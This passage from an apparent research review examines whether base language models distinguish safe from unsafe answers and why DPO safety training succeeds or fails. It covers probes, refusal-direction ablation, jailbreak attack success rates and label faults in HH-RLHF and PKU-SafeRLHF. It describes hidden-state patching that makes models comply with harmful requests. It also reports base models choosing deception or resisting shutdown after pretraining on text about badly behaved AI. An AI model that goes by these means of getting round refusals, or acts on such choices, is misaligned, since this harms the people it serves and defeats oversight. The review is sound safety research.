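The model distinguishes the safe answer from the unsafe one in its probabilities and hidden states, but not in its judgement or behaviour. It can give the refusal a much higher probability than the advice and still rarely refuse, because there are relatively few ways to write a one-sentence refusal and a vast number of ways to write a page of advice. Each page is very improbable, but together the pages take up most of the probability. The wrong judgement may also have nothing to do with safety, since "Yes" may be the more common reply to such questions in the pretraining text.

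A model can also do little harm without being able to tell a safe answer, such as a refusal, from an unsafe one, such as burglary advice. For example, it might respond to every request with another question.

If a base model's hidden states already separate safe from unsafe answers, DPO may only have to connect that difference to the output, which could take few examples and generalise well. Otherwise, the model has to learn the difference from the preference pairs.

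### Ranking answers by probability

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, tested whether Anthropic's early base models, with 13 million to 52 billion parameters, ranked better answers above worse ones. They wrote about 50 comparisons each for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and about 50 more on other behaviour. Even without a special prompt, larger models did somewhat better overall than smaller ones.

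They scored each answer $a$ to a question $q$ by how much the question raises its probability:

$$I(a,q)=\log\frac{P(a\mid q)}{P(a)}$$

Subtracting an answer's log-probability without the request from its log-probability with the request helps when answers differ greatly in length, but it can also reverse a ranking. Suppose a refusal has a log-probability of −20 after a harmful request and −26 without one, while a set of instructions has −90 after the request and −110 without it. The refusal is more probable after the request, but it scores 6 and the instructions score 20. A stock refusal fits thousands of requests, so no single request raises its probability much. Askell and colleagues found that the choice of measure significantly affected their results, so whether a base model appears to prefer safe answers may depend on the measure used.

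The test used only 50 comparisons, so a measured accuracy of 70% has a margin of error of about 13 points either way. The researchers also did not try to separate alignment from general ability, so a larger model may have chosen the better answer because it knew more.

In the same paper, larger unprompted models ranked the comparisons better but wrote more toxic continuations, after both toxic and non-toxic openings. The two tests cover different kinds of harm, so the results do not strictly contradict each other, but better ranking did not guarantee safer text.

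Rankings also depend on what comes before the question. Askell and colleagues put 14 invented conversations with a polite, helpful assistant in front of each comparison. The larger models became better at the harmlessness comparisons, even though none of the conversations showed the assistant refusing a harmful request. The prompt also reduced toxicity. Since the weights had not changed, the unprompted ranking was closer to a prediction about what kind of document the model had been given than to a fixed preference.

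### A reward derived from next-token logits

In *Generalist Reward Models*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue that any language model trained to predict the next token already contains a reward function, which they call the endogenous reward. Unlike DPO's implicit reward, it needs only one model and no preference data.

Li and colleagues use inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward that would explain someone's behaviour. They treat the text so far as a state $s$ and the next token as an action $a$, and assume that the people who wrote the training text chose their tokens to earn a high total reward, with some randomness. $Q(s,a)$ is the total reward a writer can expect after choosing $a$, including a bonus for keeping later choices varied. In the version of the theory they use, the probability of choosing $a$ is proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)}$, with a scaling constant set to one.

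A language model turns its logits $f(s,a)$ into probabilities in this same way, and pretraining fits them to the training text by maximum likelihood. Inverse reinforcement learning also fits $Q$ to that text by maximum likelihood, so the logits are one valid solution for $Q$.

To get the reward for a single token, subtract the value of the state it leads to, $s'$, from $Q(s,a)$. The value of a state is $V(s)=\log\sum_a e^{f(s,a)}$, and the definition of softmax gives $f(s,a)=\log\pi(a\mid s)+V(s)$. So

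$$r(s,a)=f(s,a)-V(s')=\log\pi(a\mid s)+V(s)-V(s')$$

When we add up the rewards over a whole answer, each intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the value after the last token is zero, what remains is

$$r(x,y)=\log\pi(y\mid x)+V(x)$$

The term $V(x)$ depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for every answer to that prompt. The endogenous reward therefore ranks answers by their raw log-probability. The derivation gives a reason to treat that ranking as a reward, but it adds no information about safety beyond the log-probabilities.

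The reward is meaningful only if the assumption about the writers holds, but people who write on the web have no single aim, and some of them give advice on burglary. Li and colleagues explain that an answer that occurs often in the training data receives a higher reward. *LC-ERD* (2026) repeats the proof for reasoning tasks and interprets the recovered reward as a measure of the training data's logical consistency, although the mathematics would also give a high reward to a common fallacy.

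Li and colleagues also prove a bound on how far preferences based on the endogenous reward can differ from those based on the writers' true reward. The bound is $\tfrac12 H\varepsilon$, where $H$ is the answer length in tokens and $\varepsilon$ is the largest error in any token's log-probability. For answers of 200 tokens and an error of only 0.01, the bound is 1, the largest difference possible. It therefore guarantees nothing for answers of ordinary length, although the reward may still work well in practice.

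### Which models produced the safety score

Li and colleagues tested the endogenous reward on RM-Bench, a benchmark of answer pairs, and it picked the better answer in 91.2% of the safety comparisons. Four reward models trained on preference data scored between 85.4% and 95.7%. However, the logits came from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model, so the result shows that a model already trained as an assistant usually scores safe answers higher than unsafe ones. As with the HyPO results, the word "base" can mislead here, because the paper's abstract also uses it for models that have had SFT.

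The experiments included only one pretrained model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and tested it on mathematics but not on safety. Reinforcement learning on the model's own endogenous reward raised its average score on five mathematics benchmarks from 33.0 to 38.8.

The method that produced the safety score also differs from the formula. Li and colleagues gave the first token a weight of 1 and multiplied the weight by 0.93 for each later token, down to a minimum of 0.03. In a 200-token answer, the first ten tokens therefore have about 40% of the total weight. Refusals are usually recognisable from their opening words, so this weighting probably helps with an instruct model, which has learned to produce such openings. A base model could do worse under the same weighting if it assigns a higher probability to "Sure" or "First" than to the opening of a refusal.

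With unequal weights, the intermediate values no longer cancel, which is a problem in theory because pretraining does not determine them. Adding the same number to every logit in one state leaves the probabilities in that state unchanged, but it changes $V(s)$ and therefore the rewards of the tokens immediately before and after that state.

Reinforcement learning on the endogenous reward would not necessarily make a base model safer. If we put $\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ into the earlier formula for the optimal model, we get

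$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\,1+1/\beta}$$

Training on this reward makes likely answers even more likely. In the earlier toy example, the starting model refused 10% of the time and complied 90% of the time. With $\beta=1$, training squares both probabilities and rescales them to sum to one, which lowers the refusal rate to 1.2%. Li and colleagues warn that a model could reward itself for socially harmful outputs that match patterns in its training data.

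### What hidden states reveal about requests

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's hidden states as input. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work*, trained probes on base and chat models from five families, ranging from 7 to 70 billion parameters. They collected harmful questions from three safety benchmarks and had GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus write ordinary questions for comparison. For each layer, they recorded the hidden state at the last token of the question and trained a probe to predict whether the question was harmful.

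Before the first layer, the probes did little better than guessing. After one layer their accuracy approached 80%, and within a few more it passed 95%. The probes were about as accurate on base models as on chat models. Zhou and colleagues conclude that models learn ethical concepts during pretraining, not during alignment.

The probes may have learned to detect something simpler than harmfulness. The harmful and ordinary questions came from different sources, so they probably also differed in topic, vocabulary and style. The poor accuracy before the first layer doesn't rule this out, because the hidden state at that point contains information about only the last token. A harder test would use questions that share most of their words, such as how to kill a computer process and how to kill a person.

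They also tested requests rather than answers. A model could recognise that a question is about burglary without representing any difference between helping and declining to help.

### A reward model built from a base model's hidden states

In *Representation-based Reward Modeling for Efficient Safety Alignment of Large Language Model*, Deng, Bai and colleagues (2025) gave three base models safe and unsafe answers to the same prompts and recorded each layer's hidden state at the last token. They trained one linear classifier per layer on labelled pairs from the SafeRLHF dataset and combined the classifiers into a single score.

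They then used this score to choose the best of several answers that the base model had written. The weights of the base model stayed the same, so any improvement had to come from the selection. The table gives the average share of unsafe answers over three benchmarks and two automatic judges, with DPO on the same dataset for comparison:

| Model | Base model | Best answer by probe score | After DPO |
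|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 41.1% | 25.1% | 25.7% |
| Llama-2-13B | 38.4% | 36.3% | 25.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26.1% | 14.4% | 10.8% |

For Llama-2-7B, selection worked as well as DPO. The model often wrote unsafe answers, but its hidden states contained enough information for selection to avoid many of them. The DPO runs appear to have started directly from the base models, though Deng and colleagues don't state this explicitly. If so, DPO made the models safer without prior SFT, but the unsafe rate doesn't show whether their answers stayed coherent.

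When Deng and colleagues plotted the hidden states, safe and unsafe answers looked more clearly separated in the 13B model than in the 7B one, yet selecting answers by probe score barely reduced the 13B model's unsafe rate. When they averaged the hidden states over all the tokens of an answer instead of using only the last token, selection raised Llama-2-7B's unsafe rate on one benchmark from 35.2% to 43.4% by one judge and from 68.3% to 77.3% by the other. A probe that separates labelled examples may therefore fail on answers the model itself writes.

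### Why a successful probe does not show a preference

A linear probe calculates $w\cdot h+b$ from a hidden state $h$ and predicts "safe" if the result is positive. If we swapped every label in the training data, the same procedure would produce $-w$ and $-b$, with the same accuracy on the swapped labels. We could then use that probe to pick the most dangerous answer instead of the safest. The hidden states contain the information that separates safe from unsafe answers, but the person who labels the data decides which kind counts as better.

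The model also might not use that information when it writes, since a probe can find a pattern that no later layer depends on. To show that the information affects behaviour, researchers have to change the hidden state and see whether the output changes.

Zhou and colleagues replaced chat models' hidden state in layer 23 with one from a harmless request while the models were producing the first token of their answer to a harmful request. The share of harmful requests carried out rose from 0.2% to 23.6% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 4.6% to 72.9% for Vicuna-13B. The earlier layers had processed the harmful request as usual, so recognising a harmful request and refusing it are at least partly separate steps. Jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's safety training, seem to work similarly. Probes on the early layers still distinguished jailbreak prompts from normal ones, even in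 models that often complied with them.

Researchers converted hidden states from the middle layers directly into tokens, a technique known as the logit lens. Harmless requests produced tokens with a positive tone in Llama-2-7B-Chat, while harmful requests produced negative ones in aligned models. In the base version of Llama-2-7B, both kinds of request produced similar formatting words, such as "answer". On this account, pretraining teaches a model to recognise harmful requests, and later training connects that recognition to refusal.

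If this is right, a base model already has the distinction between safe and unsafe answers that DPO needs to generalise, but doesn't normally use it when generating answers. The logit lens is only a partial test, though, because it shows which words a hidden state resembles and could miss a connection between this distinction and refusal.

### Asking the model to judge

Li and colleagues compared their endogenous reward, which is computed from a model's probabilities, with three ways of prompting the same Qwen instruct model to act as a judge. On the safety pairs, the endogenous reward was 91.2% accurate. Asking the model "yes" or "no" to whether an answer was good gave 86.4% accuracy, asking whether one answer was better than the other gave 80.4%, and asking for a score from 1 to 10 gave 75.5%. The model's probabilities therefore contained more usable information about these pairs than its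 verdicts did.

These results come from an instruction-tuned model, so they don't show whether a base model could do the same. The prompts also listed instruction-following, relevance, accuracy and helpfulness as criteria for the judge, but not safety. A judge that applied "helpful" literally could have preferred an answer that complied with a harmful request.

Testing a base model this way is harder because base models often fail to follow even simple instructions, including the instructions for judging, so a wrong verdict may be a formatting failure. A simple improvement is to compare the probability the model gives "Yes" after each answer. In the burglary example, suppose the model is asked whether each answer is safe and gives "Yes" a probability of 90% after the refusal and 70% after the advice. It would call both answers safe but still rank them correctly.

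### Base models that refuse

The most direct test is to send harmful requests to a base model and read its replies. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) sent 100 harmful requests from the JailbreakBench benchmark to the base models Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B. They counted a reply as a refusal if it began with a phrase such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". On average, the base models refused 48% of the harmful requests and 3% of harmless ones. The matching chat models refused 90% of the harmful requests and 3% of the harmless ones.

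The gap between 48% and 3% shows that these base models did not just refuse at random. The 48% rate also means that developers who sample on-policy from such a model would not need thousands of samples to find refusals. If each reply had an independent 48% chance of being a refusal, two samples would give one refusal and one other reply about half the time. Real prompts vary much more, and the models always refuse some and never refuse others.

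Kissane and colleagues then looked for a mechanism, following earlier work by Arditi and colleagues on chat models. They averaged the hidden states for 32 harmful instructions and for 32 harmless ones, and called the difference between the two averages the refusal direction, $d$. To strengthen refusal, they added a multiple of $d$ to the model's hidden states at one layer. To weaken it, they removed the part of every hidden state that pointed along $d$:

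$$h'=h-(h\cdot\hat d)\,\hat d,\qquad \hat d=\frac{d}{\|d\|}$$

Adding the direction made the base models refuse more than 88% of harmful requests, and refuse harmless requests too. In Qwen and Gemma, removing it almost eliminated refusals. Directions taken from the chat versions also worked in the base versions. Kissane and colleagues conclude that chat training strengthened a mechanism that already existed in Qwen and Gemma. This is stronger evidence than a probe provides, because changing the hidden state changed what the model did.

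This seems to conflict with the view that base models do not connect recognising a harmful request with refusing it. The prompts may explain part of the difference. Zhou and colleagues ended their base-model inputs with a line break, while Kissane and colleagues used markers that introduced an assistant's reply. A base model may connect harm with refusal mainly when it predicts an assistant's words. The two papers also examined different models, so only testing the same model with both formats could show whether the prompts matter.

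In the refusal experiment, the Gemma base model mostly repeated the instruction or wrote nonsense when prompted with its official chat template. Kissane and colleagues got usable replies by changing the speaker label from "model" to "assistant" and adding colons. They caution against relying on the exact refusal rates because small changes to a prompt can greatly change what a base model writes.

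### The different result for LLaMA 1

LLaMA 1 7B also refused about half of the harmful requests, but its refusals were short and blunt, whereas Vicuna, its chat version, gave long moral explanations. Adding a refusal direction made LLaMA refuse more often. When the direction came from the base model, LLaMA often responded that it did not understand the request or could not carry it out, which Kissane and colleagues call an "incompetent refusal".

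Removing the direction did not stop the LLaMA base model from refusing. In Vicuna, removal stopped refusals when the direction came from Vicuna itself, but not when it came from the base model. Refusal in the LLaMA base model may therefore depend on more than one direction, and chat training may have created a partly new mechanism instead of strengthening the old one.

This difference affects how much DPO has to teach a model. A model like Gemma 2 might only need to give an existing response more often, while a model like LLaMA 1 might have to learn a kind of refusal that it rarely produces. But LLaMA 1 was also a weaker model that sometimes just repeated the instruction, so Kissane and colleagues could not tell whether its age, its ability or its training data caused the difference.

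### Assistant text in the pretraining data

One objection is that recent base models were trained on chatbot output. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and its refusals spread across the web, so a model pretrained on later text could have learned to refuse by imitating them. Developers may also add chatbot output deliberately. Commenters on *Base LLMs refuse too* pointed out that, according to its technical report, Qwen2's pretraining data included instruction data and text generated by earlier Qwen models. The Gemma 2 report describes filtering to remove unsafe text. Neither model was trained only on unfiltered human writing, and Qwen 1.5 may not have been either.

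If so, these models refuse partly because their pretraining included something like SFT. A model learns much the same thing from an example conversation whether the developer calls that stage pretraining or fine-tuning. A successful DPO run on such a model would therefore not show that DPO works without SFT.

The objection can't explain all the refusals, because the web text in LLaMA 1's training data dates from before ChatGPT and the model still refused about half of the requests. The same discussion includes a test of Pythia-12B, which was pretrained on the Pile, an older public dataset. Pythia-12B refused 13% of harmful requests with a plain user-and-assistant format. With a system prompt that described a helpful and polite assistant, it refused all of them, though many of the refusals were incompetent.

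People refuse things in ordinary writing, and one commenter suggested that a base model would expect an assistant to have more scruples than a henchman. On this view, the model has learned how different characters behave, and the prompt determines which character it predicts. The jump in Pythia's refusal rate from 13% to 100% fits this explanation, but a preference that depends so heavily on one paragraph of prompt is not stable. Many of Pythia's replies were also incompetent refusals, so the 100% overstates how well it recognised harm.

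### Changing the pretraining data directly

Researchers have tested the effect of pretraining text by training four 6.9-billion-parameter models on different mixtures. Each model trained on 500 billion tokens of general text and then 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. The first model trained on unfiltered data. For the second, the researchers removed most documents about AI. The third received the unfiltered data plus synthetic documents in which AI systems behave badly. The fourth received the filtered data plus synthetic documents in which AI systems behave well. The synthetic documents made up about 1% of the midtraining data.

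They then described situations to each model and asked it, as an AI assistant, to choose between an acceptable action and a tempting but harmful one, such as deceiving people or resisting shutdown. Before any post-training, the model trained on unfiltered data chose the harmful action in 41% of the main set of questions. The figure was 61% for the model trained on text about badly behaved AI and 4% for the one trained on text about well-behaved AI. Removing documents about AI also reduced harmful choices, but by much less than adding the positive examples.

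So a base model can have a strong tendency towards safe choices before it sees any preference pairs, and developers can change that tendency with a small amount of text. The fall to 4% is partly because the synthetic documents covered the same situations as these questions. But the effects also appeared on 1,503 textbook questions for which the researchers had written no documents, so the models had learned something more general than the answers to particular questions.

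The models chose between two written options, which is closer to ranking answers than to behaving safely in free conversation. The questions covered the conduct of AI systems and did not ask for harmful instructions, so the results don't show how often the models would refuse such requests. The researchers also trained each model only once, so it is somewhat uncertain how much the results would differ between runs.

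All four models then went through the same post-training, with SFT on 2.15 million conversations followed by DPO on 270,000 preference pairs. The differences between them shrank but did not disappear. Without a system prompt, the model trained on text about badly behaved AI chose the harmful action 60% of the time, compared with 46% for the model trained on unfiltered data and 35% for the one trained on text about well-behaved AI. These figures may cover different questions from the base-model results, so they are better evidence of how the models rank than of how much post-training changed each one. They still suggest that the same DPO data can produce models that differ in safety if the base models differ.

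The researchers at first reported that further training on unrelated tasks made the models return to tendencies learned before post-training. When they later repeated the test with far more data, they did not find the effect, and they no longer trust the original result.

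## Faults in safety preference data that produce similar failures

Even if a base model internally separates safe answers from unsafe ones, DPO can build on this only if the preference pairs reflect the same distinction, and in public safety datasets they often don't. The trained model may then be no safer, comply more often or refuse everything, and researchers could wrongly blame the base model or the training method. Most of these data faults should also harm an instruction-tuned model, so they can't by themselves explain a collapse that happens only in base models, though some may harm base models more.

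### Wrong and inconsistent labels

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a mislabelled pair from PKU-SafeRLHF, called SafeRLHF earlier. The user asks how to hide a licence plate in order to take petrol without paying. The chosen answer helps and the rejected one doesn't, so DPO on this pair teaches the model to comply with the request.

The effect of such errors depends on whether they are random. Suppose the labels on a fraction $p$ of pairs are the wrong way round, and the model gives every correct pair the margin $m$ and every reversed pair the margin $-m$. The average loss is

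$$-(1-p)\log\sigma(m)-p\log\sigma(-m)$$

which is lowest at $m=\log\frac{1-p}{p}$. This margin is 2.2 when 10% of labels are reversed, 0.85 at 30% and zero at 50%. Random errors therefore weaken the preference that the model learns, but reverse it only if they affect more than half of the pairs.

Reversed pairs gain influence as training proceeds, because DPO gives more weight to pairs with low margins. Once the margin $m$ reaches 2.9, a reversed pair has about 19 times the weight of a correct one, so if 5% of the pairs are reversed, they have about as much total weight as the other 95%. After that, the model can lower the loss further only by memorising individual pairs.

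Because of this weighting, *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (Qi, Xu and Jin, 2025) recommends training on roughly the 10% of pairs with the lowest margins, as measured by a model that has already had preference training. This method selects pairs with strongly negative margins first, so it could also select mislabelled pairs. It beat five other selection methods on general preference data, but that doesn't show it would be safe on a noisier safety dataset.

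Several audits have tried to measure the noise in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) flagged 450 of the 8,552 test pairs as suspicious, and Gemini 3.1 Pro confirmed 191 errors. Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.8 then checked the same pairs. At least two of the three models confirmed 118 errors, and all three confirmed only 38. The paper attributes the disagreement mainly to differences in how readily each model calls a label wrong. These counts cover only pairs selected as suspicious, so they don't give an error rate for the whole dataset. For comparison, the error rate was 31.5% for flagged examples and 18.4% for randomly selected ones.

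*Elephant in the Room* (2024) describes a cleaned version of HH-RLHF that leaves out empty, repetitive, toxic and vague pairs. The cleaning removed about 5% of about 76,000 training pairs, mostly because the two answers were about equally good. It removed far more of the harmlessness test subset, where 903 of 2,307 pairs were classed as toxic. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) found that reward models' confidence fell faster on HH-RLHF than on UltraFeedback or SafeRLHF when researchers reversed some labels. This may mean HH-RLHF was noisier to begin with, but it also contains more pairs of similar answers, which could have the same effect.

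Wrong labels affect the loss in the same way whatever the starting model, so they should harm an instruction-tuned model too. Random label errors should cause weak or inconsistent refusals, not incoherent or endless text. The harm may be greater in a base model because it depends on the preference pairs for most of what it learns about refusing, while an instruction-tuned model often refuses already.

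### Labels that mix helpfulness with harmlessness

A label that correctly identifies the more helpful answer can still make a model less safe when used for training. For example, if a user asks how to break into a neighbour's house, an annotator choosing the more helpful of two answers might reasonably prefer clear instructions to a refusal. If a developer then uses this pair for safety training, DPO will make the model more likely to give the instructions.

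HH-RLHF has subsets for helpfulness and harmlessness, but each pair has only one preference label. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* used GPT-4o-mini to check 49,388 of its pairs and found that the rejected answer was safe in 87.2% of them. In one such pair, the chosen answer is "Sure, what's your question?", and the paper warns that training on pairs like this would teach the model to prefer compliance to refusal. Many of the others may concern harmless requests, where a safe rejected answer is not an error, but those pairs don't teach the model to refuse either. Only 8% of the pairs had a safe chosen answer and an unsafe rejected one. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), another audit of HH-RLHF, criticises the dataset for not defining harmlessness properly.

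PKU-SafeRLHF avoids part of this problem by recording separately which answer is more helpful, which is safer, and whether each is safe. However, the safer answer can still be harmful. In the same GPT-4o-mini check, the chosen answer was unsafe in 82.2% of 43,452 pairs from this dataset. *Negating Negatives* (2024) reports that the preferred answer was toxic in only 33.88% of pairs and that both answers were unsafe in 47.08%. These two figures must use different measures of harm or different pairs, because the preferred answer is unsafe whenever both answers are. The estimates therefore depend heavily on what counts as unsafe. For HH-RLHF, the two papers' estimates are much closer, at 6.6% and 8%.

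In *SafeDPO*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested how much the choice of label matters. They ran SFT on Alpaca-7B, an instruction-tuned model, using PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, a version of the dataset with about 27,000 training pairs, and then ran DPO with different labels. One automatic scoring model rated 45% of the SFT model's answers as safe. DPO lowered this to 36% with the helpfulness labels and raised it to 73% with the harmlessness labels.

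So a model can become less safe because DPO fitted it to faulty labels. The drop from 45% to 36% looks like the drop in refusals that Razin and colleagues attributed to likelihood displacement. The chosen answers would help to tell the two causes apart. If they comply with harmful requests, DPO would be expected to raise compliance. The first drop happened in an instruction-tuned model, so the fault does not depend on starting from a base model.

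### How SafeDPO reorders pairs by safety

SafeDPO starts with the helpfulness preference and uses the separate safety labels to correct it:

| More helpful answer | Other answer | What SafeDPO does |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe or unsafe | Keeps the pair as it is |
| Unsafe | Safe | Swaps chosen and rejected |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | Discards the pair |

In the burglary example, the refusal becomes the chosen answer. When both answers are safe, the pair still trains the model to be helpful. Kim and colleagues derive this rule by giving every unsafe answer a reward of minus infinity in the objective behind DPO. The optimal model then never gives an unsafe answer, and a safe answer always beats an unsafe one in the Bradley-Terry model.

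They also add a safety margin, $\Delta$, to the loss on pairs of a safe and an unsafe answer:

$$-\log\sigma(m-\Delta)$$

The weight on such a pair is $\sigma(\Delta-m)$ instead of $\sigma(-m)$. The main experiments use $\Delta=10$, so the weight starts at almost 1 instead of one half, and falls to one half only when $m$ reaches 10. With $\beta=0.1$, $m$ reaches 10 when the log-probability gap between the answers has widened by 100.

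The table compares SafeDPO with three versions of DPO trained from the same SFT model. The safety rates in the left-hand results column come from a different automatic scoring model than the 45% figure. The other two columns come from XSTest, a benchmark with 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones that sound harmful, such as a question about how to kill someone in a video game.

| Training | Safe answers, PKU-SafeRLHF | Safe answers, unsafe XSTest prompts | Over-refusal, XSTest |
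|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on helpfulness labels | 38.6% | 14.5% | 0% |
| The same, keeping only pairs with a safe chosen answer | 50.5% | 26.5% | 0.4% |
| DPO on harmlessness labels | 76.8% | 81.5% | 4% |
| SafeDPO | 97.2% | 100% | 12.4% |

Removing pairs with an unsafe chosen answer helped much less than swapping their labels. The removed pairs include those where a safe answer lost to a more helpful unsafe one, and these are useful for safety training once the labels are swapped.

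The reordering may not account for all of SafeDPO's advantage. Adding SafeDPO's margin to DPO trained on the harmlessness labels raised the safety rate from 76.8% to 93.9%, although Kim and colleagues report that SafeDPO gives high safety even without the margin. Human annotators rated 94% of SafeDPO's answers safe, compared with 43% for the SFT model, but the share they rated helpful fell from 87% to 50%. They had instructions to ignore safety when judging helpfulness, so refusing a harmful request could count as unhelpful.

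All the models in these experiments had SFT before SafeDPO. The theory suggests a problem for base models, because SafeDPO's optimum rules out unsafe answers but off-topic text is usually safe. In the earlier burglary example, 4 of the base model's 100 replies were refusals and 41 were off topic. If we remove the burglary advice and the remaining replies are equally helpful, the optimal model refuses 9% of the time and goes off topic the other 91%. The safety margin could also make degeneration more likely by lowering the probability of already improbable text for longer. Kim and colleagues found that a margin of 50 reduced helpfulness even in a model that had had SFT.

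### Two refusals or two harmful answers

Suppose both answers to the burglary request are refusals, and the chosen one is more polite. The pair contains no information about whether to refuse. DPO may make the model more polite, but even though every label is reasonable, it may also lower the refusal rate, as in Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment. Filtering by CHES score can remove some of these pairs.

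If both answers in a pair are harmful, the chosen one might give burglary advice but leave out how to disable the alarm. DPO then teaches the model to prefer less detailed harmful advice. The chosen answers may become more probable without the model learning to refuse.

Some repairs for DPO on base models make this second fault worse. If the chosen answers are harmful, SFT on them trains the model to give harmful advice, whether the SFT comes before DPO or is added as an extra term in the loss. A developer who adds SFT to fix a collapsing base model might therefore get fluent text but worse safety from the same dataset.

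With a fixed dataset, pairs of harmful answers should harm base and instruction-tuned models alike. Pairs of refusals may do less visible harm to a base model that rarely refuses, because it has little refusal behaviour to lose. With on-policy data, each model generates its own answers, so the same prompts and judge can produce datasets with different faults. The instruction-tuned model's dataset may contain mostly pairs of refusals, while the base model's may contain mostly pairs of harmful or incoherent answers.

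### Answers that differ in style

Developers often take the chosen answer from a strong model and the rejected one from the model they are training. For the burglary request, the chosen answer might be a well-organised refusal from GPT-4o, and the rejected one a rambling set of instructions. The answers differ in length, vocabulary and layout as well as safety. DPO can widen the margin using any of these differences, so the model may learn to write more like GPT-4o without refusing more often.

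Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, tested this on six models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, with 7 or 8 billion parameters each. They trained each model with SFT on 50,000 general and 50,000 safety examples, then with DPO on answer pairs built from 10,000 PKU-SafeRLHF prompts. Only the source of the answers in these pairs varied. To measure safety, they sent each model 100 harmful requests from the AdvBench benchmark and had GPT-4o rate the answers from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The attack success rate is the share of answers that scored 5.

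In the "own answers" column below, the model wrote several answers and a reward model picked the best and worst. In the "pool" column, the reward model picked from the answers of 11 models. The "original pairs" are the dataset's own pairs, with their human labels. In the last column, the chosen answer was always GPT-4o's and the rejected answer was always the model's own.

| Model | Own answers | Pool | Original pairs | GPT-4o over own answer |
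|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 10% | 25% | 22% | 53% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16% | 30% | 27% | 56% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 1% | 4% | 4% | 30% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 3% | 5% | 25% | 52% |
| Qwen-2-7B | 27% | 30% | 35% | 66% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 29% | 39% | 41% | 66% |

The models trained on their own answers were the safest in every case. Replacing GPT-4o with a larger open model, or with the dataset's chosen answers, gave attack success rates of 31% to 69%. Wang and colleagues report the same pattern with HH-RLHF prompts. The source of the answers made almost no difference on five general benchmarks, but these are mostly multiple-choice and would reveal little about a change in writing style.

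The original pairs are off-policy too, but they did much better than the pairs with GPT-4o. According to Wang and colleagues, both answers in an original pair come from models in the Alpaca family, so they probably share a style. This suggests that a difference in style within a pair does more harm than the pair being off-policy.

Wang and colleagues attribute this to the models learning a shortcut. A simple linear classifier trained to tell chosen answers from rejected ones separated the GPT-4o pairs almost perfectly, while its scores for the models' own answers overlapped. The DPO loss on the GPT-4o pairs also fell close to zero within a few steps, leaving little training signal for anything the shortcut missed, including safety. Pairs that the classifier could hardly separate also gave poor results. Safety was best with pairs in between, where the answers differed clearly enough for the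 models to learn from them.

They did not identify which features made up the shortcut. In one setup, the attack success rate was 51%. It became 49% when they matched the average lengths of chosen and rejected answers, 60% when they cleaned up formatting, and 53% when they matched relevance scores. With only 100 test requests, all of these changes could be due to chance.

Another explanation is that some of the rejected answers were refusals. When Wang and colleagues paired the model's own answer with GPT-4o's, they always labelled the model's answer as rejected, apparently without checking whether it was unsafe. Their models had already had SFT on safety data and probably refused some of the prompts. DPO would then have made those refusals less likely, which combines the style fault with the problem of two refusals in a pair. In the safest setup, a reward model chose both answers, so that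 setup may have done better partly because its labels were better.

The safety scores are also hard to interpret. After training on its own answers, Llama-2-7B had an attack success rate of 10% by GPT-4o's ratings but 66% by a keyword test for refusal phrases. Many of its answers were therefore neither fully harmful nor standard refusals. They may have been mild or evasive, but off-topic text would also score well on GPT-4o's ratings.

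This fault should affect instruction-tuned models, since Wang and colleagues saw it after SFT. It could be worse for a base model. Even in their experiment, the models' own answers contained stray input markers and speaker labels, and a base model would produce far more of these. DPO could then separate preferred from rejected answers by tidiness alone. The model would probably write more like an assistant without becoming safer, rather than collapse into repetition.

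### Borrowed answers that did improve safety

In *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*, Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025) also paired chosen answers from other models with rejected answers from the model being trained, but their models became safer. They built Egida, a dataset of 2,949 harmful requests, and used jailbreak templates to expand it to 61,830 prompts. They ran DPO on the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (7 and 72 billion).

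For each model, the researchers kept only the prompts that had drawn an unsafe answer and used that answer as the rejected one. The chosen answers came from Mistral 7B and Phi 3 Small, which they instructed to respond as safely as possible. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, checked these answers before the researchers reviewed them. DPO reduced attack success rates by 10% to 30% on topics and jailbreak styles that did not appear in training. Three of the four models made most of their gains within about 2,000 pairs.

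These results don't necessarily conflict with those of Wang and colleagues, because the two experiments make different comparisons. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues compare each model before and after DPO, but don't try the models' own refusals as chosen answers. Wang and colleagues compare different sources of answers, but their full table of results has no row for the models before DPO. Borrowed answers might improve safety, and a model's own answers might improve it more.

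The preference pairs also differ, which could matter. Every Egida pair contrasts a verified safe answer with an unsafe one, so even a model that partly relies on style has a consistent safety difference to learn from. The starting models differed too. Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 had already received SFT and preference training from their developers, so DPO may only have had to extend their existing refusals to jailbreak prompts. For the two smaller models, Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues also used a learning rate five times lower than Wang and colleagues did. Neither paper isolates the effects of these differences.

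The starting model mattered even among instruction-tuned models. Llama-3.1-8B became safer than the much larger Qwen-2.5-72B after about 1,000 pairs. So 2,000 pairs of this kind may not teach a base model to refuse.

### Refusals that the model would not write

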